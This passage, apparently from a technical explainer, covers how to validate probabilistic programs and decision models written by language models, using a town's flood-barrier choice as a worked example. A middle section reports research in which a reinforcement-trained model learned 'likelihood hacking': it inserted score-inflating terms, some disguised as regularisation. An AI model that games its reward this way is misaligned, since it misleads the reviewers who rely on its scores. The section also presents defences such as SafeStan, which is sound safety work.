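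One common fault is a number on the wrong scale. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) gives the example of code that supplies a variance where the software expects a standard deviation, the variance's square root. Suppose the river's highest level varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The faulty code supplies 0.25 instead, which makes the river look steadier than it is. If the records were in centimetres, the same code would supply 2,500 instead of 50, and the river would look far more variable than it is.

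A program can also use the same data twice. In the town's program for p, this happens if the line that observes two floods in ten decades is repeated. The estimate hardly changes, from 5/30 (0.167) to 7/40 (0.175), so nothing looks wrong. But the program now counts the ten decades of archives as twenty, so it reports more certainty than the records justify.

Programs often use logarithms for skewed quantities such as flood damage, where a few losses are enormous, and this can lead to errors. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, averaging them and converting back gives the median loss, but expected cost is calculated from the mean. With a median of 12m and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, the mean is 12m × e^0.5, or about 20m. A program that used 12m by mistake would put the cost of doing nothing at 1.8m and the cost of buying at 2.36m, so the town would not buy.

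The last fault is in the software that does the inference. For most probabilistic programs, a computer can't calculate the exact answer directly. Instead, a sampler moves through possible values of the unknowns and visits the more probable ones more often, a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The visited values approximate the posterior, which is the distribution of the unknowns given the data. If the sampler gets stuck or stops too early, the values describe a different distribution.

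### The standard checks

Statisticians have checks for all of these faults:

| Check | What the reviewer does | What it can reveal | Real data needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior predictive simulation | Runs the program forwards and looks at the data it invents | Absurd priors, swapped arguments, wrong units | No |
| Recovery of known parameters | Picks a value, simulates data from it and sees whether the program finds it again | Gross errors in the code | No |
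| Simulation-based calibration | Repeats that test for many values drawn from the prior | Ranges that are too narrow, too wide or off-centre | No |
| Convergence diagnostics | Compares several runs of the sampler | A sampler that got stuck or stopped early | Only something to fit |
| Posterior predictive check | Fits the real data, simulates new data and compares the two | Assumptions that cannot reproduce the data | Yes |

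*Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) starts by checking the priors. Flood records simulated from the town's Beta(3, 17) prior average 1.5 severe floods in ten decades. If the language model had swapped the two numbers, they would average 8.5, and anyone who knows the river would say that was too many.

For the recovery test, the town could set p to 0.3, simulate a very long archive and see whether the program returns about 0.3. The program that counts its data twice would pass, because a long archive pulls its estimate to the right place too. Simulation-based calibration can catch it. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) writes the procedure out as a loop, which for the town would be:

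1. Draw a value p₀ from the prior.
2. Simulate ten decades of floods with that value.
3. Fit the program to the simulated floods and collect S draws of p from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws are below p₀. This count is the rank of p₀.

After many repetitions, every rank from 0 to S should occur about equally often. A program that counts its data twice gives ranges that are too narrow, so p₀ falls outside them too often and the ranks cluster near 0 and S.

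*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018), which introduced the method, limits it to the computational side of an analysis. The simulated floods come from the program's own assumptions, so the test cannot show whether those assumptions suit the river. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that code that ignores the data and returns the prior also passes, since p₀ came from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) catches such code by also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, such as their likelihood.

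The main convergence diagnostic is R-hat, which compares the variation between separate runs of the sampler with the variation within each run. It is close to 1 when the runs agree. Two others are the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws the sampler's output is equivalent to, and the number of divergences, which are steps where the sampler's numerical approximation broke down. In one of Kanda and colleagues' tests, a program from an unassisted Llama 3 8B scored −21.6 for predicting left-out data, far better than the −152.3 of their own system's program. But the Llama program's R-hat was 4.13 and its effective sample size was 4, so its score could not be trusted.

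A posterior predictive check uses the fitted program to simulate new data, then compares them with the real data. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) explains that the program fits badly if the real data have features that would be very unlikely in the simulated data. Suppose a program fits a bell curve to the river's yearly peaks. Its simulated centuries could match the real average and spread, yet never include a peak as high as the highest on record. A reviewer who compared only averages would miss this failure, which matters because the town's p depends entirely on the highest peaks.

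### What the checks find in language models' programs

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured how often each check catches a fault. They planted faults in 200 programs, such as using a bell curve to model data with extreme outliers, and paired each program with a correct version. Every faulty program ran and passed ordinary unit tests, which here checked only that it produced finite numbers in the right format.

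| Check | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration | 5% | 5% |
| Convergence diagnostics | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Prediction of held-out data | 59% | 0% |
| The last three together | 88% | 2% |

Simulation-based calibration did no better than chance because most of the planted faults were wrong assumptions, which it is not meant to detect. The 88% is higher than a reviewer could expect in practice, because the held-out test compared each program's score with the correct program's. Without the correct program, the checks caught 62%, or 78% when software also fitted a small library of standard alternatives and used the best of them as the benchmark. Two programs that make the same predictions but differ in what they assume causes what will get the same result on every one of these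 checks.

Faults that nobody had planted were common too. Xu and colleagues had nine language models write programs from neutral descriptions of a task. Among the programs that ran, the share with wrong statistical assumptions ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o-mini, and unit tests caught none of these errors. Newer language models may do better.

The researchers then asked all but the weakest language models to repair 98 of these programs. When given the results of the statistical checks, the language models fixed 84%. With a code review from another language model they fixed 71%, and with no feedback 46%. When told that all unit tests had passed, they fixed only 36%. A reviewer who wants a language model to look for faults should therefore not tell it that the code passed its tests.

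RefineStat, a system by Kanda and colleagues, builds such checks into the writing of the program. It works with small language models that run on ordinary hardware. It rejects invalid statements as the language model writes them, then runs the program and computes seven diagnostics. If too few pass, the language model rewrites the part that describes the data or the part that sets the priors. The share of programs that ran rose from about 10% to between 45% and 50%. However, the system accepts a program that passes five of the seven diagnostics, so one with a bad R-hat could get through, and a reviewer should require convergence separately.

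### Programs that inflate their own scores

Some tools generate many programs and keep the one with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability a program assigns to the observed data, averaged over its unknowns. This comparison is fair only if every program is normalised, meaning that its probabilities for all the data sets that could have occurred add up to 1. If Z(y) is the marginal likelihood of data y, then:

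Σ Z(y) = 1, summed over every possible y

The probabilities that a normalised program assigns to all possible datasets sum to one (for continuous data, the densities integrate to one). The program can therefore make the observed data more probable only by making other data less probable. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "likelihood hacking" for programs that break this rule.

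Using a data point twice is a simple way to break the rule that probabilities must total 1. Suppose a program predicts tomorrow's river level with a bell curve centred on 3 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The level turns out to be 3.05 metres, where the curve has a height of 3.52. For continuous data, this height is the score. It can exceed 1 because only the area under the curve has to equal 1. If the program observes the reading twice, the software multiplies the two heights and the score rises to 12.4, even though the curve is no closer to the reading. The squared curve has an area of 2.8, so it no longer describes probabilities.

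In centimetres, the height would be 0.0352, and squaring it would lower the score. Double counting is an error whether it raises or lowers the score, so a modest score does not rule it out.

Karwowski and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn such tricks when rewarded for high scores. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write programs that explain three yes-or-no observations. The reward was the logarithm of the program's marginal likelihood. Three yes-or-no observations have only eight possible outcomes, so the researchers could add up a program's probabilities over all eight. They flagged a program if the total differed from 1 by more than about 5%.

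The two training runs lasted 29 and 28 steps, with about 800 programs per step. In each run, one of the eight programs checked at step 5 was not normalised. In later checks of five to ten programs each, at most 12.5% were not normalised in the first run and at most 20% in the second. A few programs reached the reward ceiling of 20, which implies a "probability" of at least 485 million.

Every program with a reward above 3 contained a statement that added points directly to the score. Such statements appeared in 4.6% of the working programs in the first run and 3.6% in the second. A rough automatic classifier found exploits of any kind in 0.8% of 1,400 programs from seven language models without this training. The gap probably reflects the training, but the rates come from different measures. The prompt also listed the score-adding command as permitted.

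Some of the added terms had names like "regularisation". Real regularisation is a legitimate technique for discouraging extreme estimates, so a reviewer skimming the code could easily accept the label. It is safer to find every line that changes the score but is neither a prior nor an observation of data, and check how it affects the total. If the data are yes-or-no outcomes or counts, a log marginal likelihood above zero also proves that something is wrong, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

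A town that asks a chatbot for a single program faces little risk from exploits. The risk grows when a tool generates many programs and picks the one with the highest score. If 0.8% of programs contain an exploit, a batch of 100 has a better than even chance of containing at least one, and choosing by score favours any exploit that raises the score.

### What SafeStan rules out

Karwowski and colleagues also designed a restricted language in which likelihood hacking is impossible. It has three main rules:

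- A program must use each data point exactly once, as an observation, before doing anything else with it. It cannot look at the data first and set its predictions to match.
- A program cannot add anything else to its score.
- Every observation must use a proper distribution, one whose total probability is 1.

Any program in this language is provably normalised, whatever its inputs. Each data point contributes one factor, which sums to 1 over that data point's possible values, so the product of the factors sums to 1 over all possible datasets. This makes programs' scores comparable, because a program's average score on new data equals a constant minus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the program's, so the program with the higher average score is closer to the true distribution.

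The theorem does not guarantee that a program describes the world well. A program that gives a severe flood a probability of 0.5 in every decade is normalised, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but it would be a terrible guide for the town. The proof also does not cover practical failures such as numerical overflow.

SafeStan applies the rules to Stan, a widely used language for probabilistic programs. A second checker, SafePyMC, looks for the same exploits in programs for the Python library PyMC. It rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted the one honest program, but one program is too few to estimate how often it would reject honest programs. SafePyMC can never be complete, because Python code can alter itself while running.

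To see how much the rules restrict honest users, the researchers had a language model try to translate 1,163 existing Stan programs into SafeStan. About 62% fit unchanged or with minor edits, and the researchers estimate that two additions to SafeStan would raise this to 79.5%. The most common obstacle was a prior that is flat over an infinite range, which many statisticians use in good faith. A program that SafeStan rejects therefore needs a closer look, but it is not necessarily an attempt to cheat.

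They also tried using a language model, GPT-5.2, as a judge during a separate training run. It labelled 9,198 of 9,203 programs honest and five as likelihood hacking, and the system penalised the three hacking verdicts that the judge gave with high confidence. A check that added up the probabilities found no exploits in 420 programs sampled from training with the judge, compared with 11 in 961 from training without any safeguard. A judge can recognise a suspicious term that no rule mentions, but it can't guarantee that a program is free of exploits.

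### Testing predictions and testing samplers

In *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026), a coding agent writes a Stan program, runs it, and keeps or reverts each change based on the convergence diagnostics and how well the program predicts held-out data. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main tests, cannot see the held-out data.

On an artificial data set with outliers, the agent cut the prediction error from 2.16 to 1.23 in 11 rounds of changes. A model with perfect knowledge of the process would have had an error of 1.14. Most of the gain came in the first round, when the agent replaced the bell curve with a distribution that allows for outliers and the straight line with a curve. Later, R-hat rose to 1.52 because the sampler kept mixing up ordinary points and outliers, so the agent held the spread of the outliers constant.

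Repeated testing against the same held-out data can lead to overfitting, where a program adapts to quirks of that data. On another data set, the agent's program scored 1.401, slightly better than the true process at 1.404. Nothing can reliably predict better than the true process, so Dürr attributes the difference to mild overfitting. The town could avoid this by setting aside some records that are never used to score the agent's programs. The scoring also relies on the probabilities that each program computes for the held-out data, so a program whose probabilities add up to more than one could get an unfairly good score.

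Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *AI4BayesCode*, take the statistical assumptions as given and check whether the code implements them correctly. Their system first presents its interpretation of the request as formulas, a diagram and a table for the user to confirm. A language model then assembles a sampler from tested parts. The system compiles the sampler, runs more than twenty checks for common mistakes, and tests it on simulated data.

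With Claude Opus 4.7, the system produced samplers that passed these checks for all 136 descriptions in a benchmark. Where a trusted implementation existed, the samplers almost always agreed closely with it. Using the checks during generation seems to matter a good deal, since only 28 of 80 samplers passed when Zou and colleagues applied them only afterwards. They warn that silent errors can still survive the checks, and advise users to repeat important analyses in established software where they can.

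AutoStan can favor a program that predicts well for the wrong reasons, while AI4BayesCode can produce code that correctly implements a bad description of the river.

### Rebuilding decision models with a known answer

Health economists can test code more directly by asking a language model to rebuild a published decision model and comparing the results. In *Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools*, a November 2026 conference abstract, Hirst and Yakob gave two publications to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both models produced code that ran, though GPT-5.5's needed one repair. Claude's version of a decision model of pain treatment gave costs within about 0.1% of the published ones. GPT-5.5's version gave costs that were 10% to 18% too low, because it had misread how long patients stay on the drugs.

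Both language models matched the total quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) almost exactly. But a choice between treatments depends on the difference between their totals, and GPT-5.5 got that difference wrong by up to 17.5% and Claude by up to 5.8% in a cancer example. A small error in a total can cause a large error in the difference. If two treatments give 5.0 and 5.2 QALYs, a 1% error in the first changes the difference by a quarter.

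Comparing only the final figure can hide errors as well. *Feasibility of Replicating a Published Health Economic Model From an ICER Report* describes a GPT-4-based system that rebuilt a decision model for an Alzheimer's drug. The rebuilt model gave $279,637 per QALY gained, 10% above the published $254,000. Its health gain was 14% too low and its extra cost 4.6% too low, so the two errors partly cancelled out in the cost per QALY.

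Language models seem to do better when someone else supplies the inputs. Patel and Cook, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Automated Health Economic Model Development*, gave their system a complete sheet of parameters for each of four decision models, and its cost-effectiveness ratios came within 10% of the published ones. Gupta, van Rensburg and colleagues, in *Validating Generative AI (Claude-in-Excel Add-in)*, had Claude extract the inputs from publications as well, three times for each of four decision models. It got over 90% of the inputs right, but its accuracy for the difference in QALYs was 66% at best. Claude also handled discounting and the length of each time step inconsistently. An experienced modeller took four to eight hours to reach the point where further prompts stopped helping.

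As with the published networks, agreement does not show that the publication is right. Anyone running this test should also remove the printed results from the language model's input.

### When there are no data

The town's original decision model has no data and no known answer. Because it infers nothing, posterior predictive checks and convergence diagnostics don't apply, but prior predictive simulation does. If the town plans to add river records later, it can also test the program that estimates p on simulated records before the real ones arrive.

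Other tests check conditions that must hold whatever the numbers are. *Using Claude AI to replicate decision models*, a health economist's account of building instructions for Claude, includes several. For example, a patient's probabilities of staying in the same health state or moving to each of the others at the next time step must add up to one, and the number of simulated patients must stay constant.

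Such tests can miss serious errors. In the same account, Claude questioned a line of code that used each discounting exponent twice (0, 0, 1, 1 and so on), then decided it was a half-cycle correction, an adjustment for events that happen partway through a time step, and made it the default. This explanation looks wrong. Repeating each exponent discounts by whole years when each step lasts six months. With one-year steps, the same line would discount the tenth year by four years instead of nine, and a check that the patient numbers add up would still pass.

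For the town, the most useful tests set the inputs to values where the answer is obvious:

- If p = 0, doing nothing should cost nothing and buying should cost 2m.
- If e = 0, the barrier never holds, so buying should cost exactly 2m more than doing nothing.
- If e = 1, buying should cost exactly 2m, whatever p is.
- If the town enters every amount in thousands instead of millions, both totals should be 1,000 times larger. If they are not, the code contains an amount that nobody entered.

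A program that simulates floods instead of calculating the averages also needs a check that it runs enough simulations. With 1,000 simulated decades for each option, the 0.4m advantage of buying has a standard error of about 0.25m, so the program would recommend the wrong option in about one run in eighteen. With 100,000 decades, the standard error falls to 0.025m, and the recommendation should be the same every time.

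## Finding which guesses decide the recommendation

Suppose the town has tested its code but has not yet found the 40 records that moved p to 0.05. Its decision model still rests on the language model's four guesses, and it cannot afford to research them all. Some algebra narrows the search. Buying makes sense only if the barrier costs less than the damage it can be expected to prevent:

20m × p × e > 2m, which means p × e > 0.1

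The guesses give 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, so the advice is to buy. But if the true values are each 10% lower, the product is 0.135 × 0.72 = 0.097, and the town should not buy. Either error alone would leave the product at 0.108, which still favors buying.

### How small errors grow

A calculation can create false precision from inputs that look suitably rough, though people tend to look for it in single numbers, such as a probability of 0.1473. The town's calculation multiplies three guesses to get an expected saving of 2.4m, so their percentage errors roughly add up. It then subtracts the 2m price, which leaves a small difference between two large amounts. If p is 10% lower, the saving falls by 10%, to 2.16m, but the advantage of buying falls by 60%, from 0.4m to 0.16m.

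That ratio of percentage changes, here 6, is one way to measure the problem. Another is to work out how exact the inputs would have to be. Rounded to one decimal place, 0.4m means between 0.35m and 0.45m. Even if the other three numbers were exact, the town would need to know p, the ten-year flood probability, to within about 0.003 to justify that precision, and nobody knows it that well.

For a decision, though, the most useful measure is how far each guess can move before the advice changes.

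### Changing one guess, then two

A one-way sensitivity analysis changes one input and holds the others fixed. For the town, it gives these thresholds:

| Input | Guess | The advice reverses if the true value is | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a severe flood, p | 0.15 | below 0.125 | −17% |
| Probability that the barrier holds, e | 0.8 | below 0.67 | −17% |
| Damage | 20m | below 16.7m | −17% |
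| Price | 2m | above 2.4m | +20% |

The margins in the table are nearly equal, so which guess matters most depends on how wrong each one could plausibly be. A written quote would settle the price, but a language model's probability for a rare event can easily be off by far more than a sixth.

One-way analysis also misses errors that change the recommendation only in combination. If p, e and the damage are each 5% lower than the guesses and the price is 5% higher, every input is well inside its own threshold. But the expected saving is 2.06m and the price is 2.1m, so the town shouldn't buy.

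A two-way analysis changes two inputs together. Each cell below shows the advantage of buying, in millions:

| | e = 0.6 | e = 0.7 | e = 0.8 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| p = 0.10 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| p = 0.15 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| p = 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| p = 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

A council can use this table without agreeing on either number. Members who think p is at least 0.20 should vote to buy even if they distrust the manufacturer, and members who think it is 0.10 or less should vote against even if they believe the barrier holds nine times in ten. The engineer's opinion of the barrier matters only to members who think p is around 0.15.

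The method doesn't scale well. The 99 parameters of the Ayurvedic network form 4,851 pairs. Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues explain in *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks* that analysts hardly ever vary three or more parameters systematically, because the computation takes too long and the results are very hard to picture.

### What one table entry can do to a conclusion

The town's expected costs change in a straight line as p changes. Many decision models also use evidence, such as a medical test result, to calculate posterior probabilities, which follow a curve with a simple form.

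Any one table entry, x, appears at most once in the product that gives the probability of a complete combination of states. Adding up such products gives a straight-line function of x, provided that the other entries in the same row adjust in proportion so that the row still adds up to one. A posterior divides one such sum by another:

P(y | evidence) = P(y, evidence) / P(evidence) = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

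The constants a, b, c and d depend on the rest of the network. Only their ratios matter, so three runs of the software at different values of x are normally enough to determine the whole curve.

Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, a paper that first appeared in 2002, give an example with a small network about fire alarms. There is smoke in a building, but nobody has reported people leaving. The network puts the probability of a fire at 0.25. If x is the probability of smoke when there is no fire, then:

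P(fire | evidence) = 0.003165 / (0.9684x + 0.003165)

Lowering x from 0.01 to 0.003 raises the probability of a fire to about one half. Few experts could say with confidence which value is right.

Chan and Darwiche's software, SamIam, searches for changes like this. When they wanted the probability of a fire to be at least 0.5, it found five entries that could each achieve this if changed alone. Three of the changes were implausible, including one that raised the chance that people leave without an alarm from 0.001 to 0.923. That left two entries to debate, the chance of smoke without a fire and the prior probability of a fire. A reviewer can do the same by finding the smallest change to each entry that would reverse the advice and asking an expert which changes are believable.

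They also proved a limit that holds for every Bayesian network. It uses odds, O = P/(1 − P). If someone changes one table entry x of a variable with two states, then for any posterior probability y:

|ln O′(y) − ln O(y)| ≤ |ln O′(x) − ln O(x)|

The dashes mark the odds after the change. So doubling the odds of one entry can at most double or halve the odds of any conclusion.

The limit explains why tiny changes to an entry near zero can matter. Going from 0.01 to 0.003 divides the odds by more than three, while the same-sized step from 0.5 to 0.493 changes them by about 3%. The limit also shows that conclusions near 0 or 1 are safer. If an entry rises from 0.10 to 0.15, a posterior of 0.90 is certain to stay at 0.85 or above. A posterior of 0.60 is certain to stay at 0.55 or above only if the entry rises no further than 0.12.

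This limit applies to one entry at a time. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) extends the analysis to several entries and shows how to find the combined change that disturbs the network least. Both results concern how far a probability moves, but a very small move can reverse a recommendation that was already close to its threshold, as the town's is.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

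In an uncertainty analysis, the analyst gives every input a probability distribution. Software then draws a value for each input, computes the result, and repeats this many times. Suppose the town considers all values of p from 0.05 to 0.25 equally likely, and likewise all values of e from 0.6 to 1. Buying is then cheaper in about 61% of the draws.

This method handles any number of inputs at once, but as van der Gaag and colleagues point out, the resulting spread doesn't show which inputs caused it. The draws also scatter around the original guesses, so if the language model overestimated both p and e, the whole spread is in the wrong place.

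If a town cannot say which values in a range are more likely, it can use the range alone, as an interval or set of probabilities. The recommendation is robust if the same option is best for every value in the set. With e = 0.8, buying is best for every p from 0.13 to 0.20.

However, the town has to compare the two options at the same p, and buying is cheaper at every value of p in that range. Doing nothing costs between 2.6m and 4.0m and buying costs between 2.52m and 2.8m, but the overlap between these intervals is no reason for doubt.

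If p could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25, neither option is better across the whole range, and the town should conclude that its model does not settle the question. To choose, it needs more information or some further rule. *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian networks* describes methods for finding which vague inputs do most to make the result vague, so that analysts can narrow those first.

Intervals still involve guessing, because someone has to choose their endpoints. If the language model chooses them, the intervals may well be too narrow.

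### What it is worth to find out

Thresholds show which guesses could reverse the advice, but not how much the town should pay to improve them. The value of perfect information answers that question:

value = E[max U] − max E[U]

The first term is the expected utility if the town learns the truth before it chooses. The second is the expected utility if it has to choose now. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25, and e is 0.8:

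| p | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of buying | Cost if the town knows p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0m | 2.2m | 1.0m (does nothing) |
| 0.15 | 3.0m | 2.6m | 2.6m (buys) |
| 0.25 | 5.0m | 3.0m | 3.0m (buys) |
| Average | 3.0m | 2.6m | 2.2m |

Knowing p would be worth 2.6m − 2.2m = 0.4m. All of this comes from the first row, where there is a one-in-three chance of saving 1.2m by not buying. (It is a coincidence that the advantage of buying is also 0.4m.)

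The average costs of the two options equal the costs the town calculated with p at 0.15. Expected cost is linear in p, so averaging it over several possible values of p gives the cost at their mean. If the town has to decide today, it can use the mean and ignore the uncertainty about p. The uncertainty matters when the town is choosing whether to decide today or wait for a study. A study would be worth nothing if p were certain to be 0.15, or if p could only be 0.13, 0.15 or 0.17, since the town would buy whichever value was correct.

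Using the mean for each guess can give the wrong result if p and e are related. Suppose a river that floods more often also breaks through the barrier more often, so that e is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the three values of p. The average of p × e is then 0.113, not the 0.12 found by multiplying the separate averages, which makes the case for buying weaker.

The same calculation can rank the guesses. If p is 0.15 and e is equally likely to be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, knowing e is worth only about 0.07m. The one-way analysis gave p and e the same margin, but on these assumptions the town should pay a hydrologist to estimate p before it pays an engineer to estimate e.

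A real study is worth less than perfect information because it can be wrong. Suppose a survey reports "low risk" 80% of the time when p is 0.05, and 10% of the time when p is 0.15 or 0.25. Acting on the result would save the town 240,000 on average, before paying for the survey, so the town should commission it if it costs 50,000 but not if it costs 300,000.

All these figures depend on the spread of p, which is another guess. If the language model gives too narrow a range, such as 0.13 to 0.17, further research will look worthless. The town would then buy the barrier without looking for the 40 records that would have changed its decision.

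### The dispute over noisy probabilities

Experiments in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996) suggest that analysts worry too much about exact probabilities. The experiments tested Bayesian networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases. Large amounts of random noise in the probabilities reduced diagnostic performance only modestly, as did adding diseases that the networks didn't contain. Replacing four levels of severity with a simple "present" or "absent" made no significant difference.

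Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) describe the noise experiments in detail in a companion paper, also from 1996, called *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* They used three networks, with 42, 146 and 245 variables, and added random errors to the logarithm of the odds. At the lowest noise level, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. At the highest level, the factor was a thousand. The researchers made 270 noisy networks and measured the probability that each assigned to the true diagnosis, averaged over many simulated patients. Noise in the links between diseases and findings did the most harm, but even that harm was small relative to the size of the errors.

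The scoring method explains part of this. Henrion and colleagues compare two imaginary programs on patients who each have a 70% chance of a disease. The first program always gives a probability of 0.7. The second randomly gives 1.0 half the time and 0.4 the other half. Both assign the same average probability to the truth, 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

The two programs are not equally good for making decisions. Suppose doctors treat anyone whose probability is above 0.5. With the first program, they treat every patient and make the right decision 70% of the time. With the second, they treat a random half and are right only 50% of the time. Henrion and colleagues' own example shows that an average score can hide much worse decisions, although they expected decisions to be at least as robust as diagnoses.

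The amount of evidence also helped. With every finding available, the original networks gave the true diagnosis an average probability of 0.978, and Chan and Darwiche's limit implies that errors in the tables change probabilities this close to 1 very little. The town has no test results that could outweigh a bad guess for p. It is also making a prediction, and Henrion and colleagues warn that predictions may be more sensitive to such errors than diagnoses are.

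Other studies are less reassuring. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013, originally 1991) reports that Pathfinder, a diagnostic network, could barely tell diseases apart when its probabilities were random. Adding noise to the expert's numbers did less harm, and results were better when the noise was smaller. This is compatible with the liver experiments, which also started from sensible numbers and altered them, but it means those experiments do not justify filling a table with arbitrary numbers.

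Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, argue that comparisons of sensitivity may be valid only while the noisy probabilities cluster around a single peak. At all three noise levels that Henrion and colleagues used, the values instead pile up near 0 and 1. Van der Gaag and colleagues add that later analyses of real networks have found some conclusions highly sensitive to individual table entries.

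The more important gap for language models is that random errors partly cancel out, unlike shared errors. Suppose the true p and e are each 10% above or below the town's guesses, decided by separate coin tosses. The advice is then wrong only if both are lower, which happens one time in four. If the language model overestimates both by that much, the advice is always wrong. Henrion and colleagues suggested testing noise that imitates systematic human biases. Using their results to support a language model's numbers would require the same test with language models' biases.

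### The Reactor Safety Study

Understated uncertainty has misled experts on a much larger scale. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated how likely a reactor core was to melt. No commercial reactor had had such an accident, so the analysts estimated how likely the components were to fail and combined those probabilities. The press release put the chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. The study reported that its final probability was uncertain by a factor of 5.

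Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that a factor of 5 was too small. They couldn't say what the right factor was, or whether the estimated risk was too high or too low.

Their clearest example is the chance that three neighbouring control rods all fail. The analysts took the chance of one rod failing as about 1 in 10,000, and made two calculations:

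- If the rods fail independently, the probability is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹².
- If all three fail in 1% of the cases where one fails, it is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.

They then multiplied the two results and took the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The study reported a single number, so later steps in the calculation did not include the millionfold gap between the two assumptions. The reviewers recommended giving bounds in such cases and carrying them through to the final result.

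They also objected that the analysts had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences. They did not reject the method or the use of expert opinion for missing numbers, but they wanted the study to label the numbers that were opinions.

Defenders of the study agreed that its error bars were too narrow. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, found them too narrow by a factor of 13. It also argued that the study's estimate of the average risk was probably 12 times too high, so reactors were safer than the study implied.

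In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. In separate instructions, it still allowed staff to use the estimates to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account (Hendrie, 1979). This was sensible, because an error that affects two designs equally can leave their ranking unchanged.

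The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later, and the study had foreseen the importance of small coolant leaks and operator error, according to NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Lewis and colleagues had already complained that the NRC was neglecting those findings. The debate over the study's total risk estimate had distracted attention from them, though they were more useful.

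A sensitivity analysis can only vary what is already in the calculation, so wider error bars would not have fixed everything. A later NRC study, NUREG-1150, lists types of failure that analysts had recognised less well in 1975, including leaking seals on coolant pumps.

### Exploring scenarios without fixed probabilities

Some planners stop using probabilities when nobody can justify them. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where people cannot determine how a system works, how likely its possible futures are or how to value the outcomes. In these situations, planners can use methods such as Robust Decision-Making to test each plan against many plausible futures. They look for a plan that does acceptably in most of those futures and that people can adapt later.

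For the town, this approach makes the raised embankment more attractive. It costs 1m and holds in half of all severe floods. The table shows each option's regret in millions, meaning how much more it costs than the best option for that value of p:

| p | Do nothing | Raise the embankment | Buy the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
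| Largest regret | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The embankment is never more than 0.5m worse than the best choice, so it suits a town that doesn't know which values of p are more likely.

Language models can help set up this kind of analysis. Pei and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.2 Instant turn written descriptions into programs that take a plan and a scenario and return the outcomes. It produced acceptable programs for two hypothetical problems, one about a polluted lake and one about an electricity market, after a few rounds of human correction. The researchers corrected each draft until it matched a full description they already had, which a town would not have. The lake problem is also a standard example with public code, which the model may have seen in training.

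Leaving out probabilities also has drawbacks, because the recommendation then depends heavily on which scenarios are included. Adding a future in which p is 0.4 raises the embankment's largest regret to 1.4m and makes the barrier the better choice, however unlikely that future is. The choice of rule also matters. A town that wants the lowest expected cost in the worst of the three original scenarios should buy the barrier (3.0m), not raise the embankment (3.5m).

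Ignoring probabilities can also waste evidence. Once the town has 40 comparable records with only one severe flood, it has good reason to give p = 0.25 much less weight than p = 0.05. Exploring many inputs also takes a lot of computing, since ten inputs with five values each make almost 10 million combinations.

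## Rebuilding the decision model to see what depends on the builder

The town can have the decision model rebuilt many times from the same brief to see whether the recommendation depends on how the language model set up the problem, for instance whether it treated a higher embankment as an option. Varying the numbers within one structure cannot show this. If the rebuilt models lead to different recommendations, the town can look for the modelling choices that explain the difference.

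### The procedure

For the town, it could go like this:

1. *Plan.* The town writes two wordings of the brief and picks three language models from different companies. It also picks two viewpoints to state in the prompt, one keen to protect the town and one reluctant to spend. With two repeats of each combination, that makes 24 builds.
2. *Build separately.* Each build gets a new conversation and no access to the others. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, report that AI agents in trial runs without such isolation found and copied each other's work.
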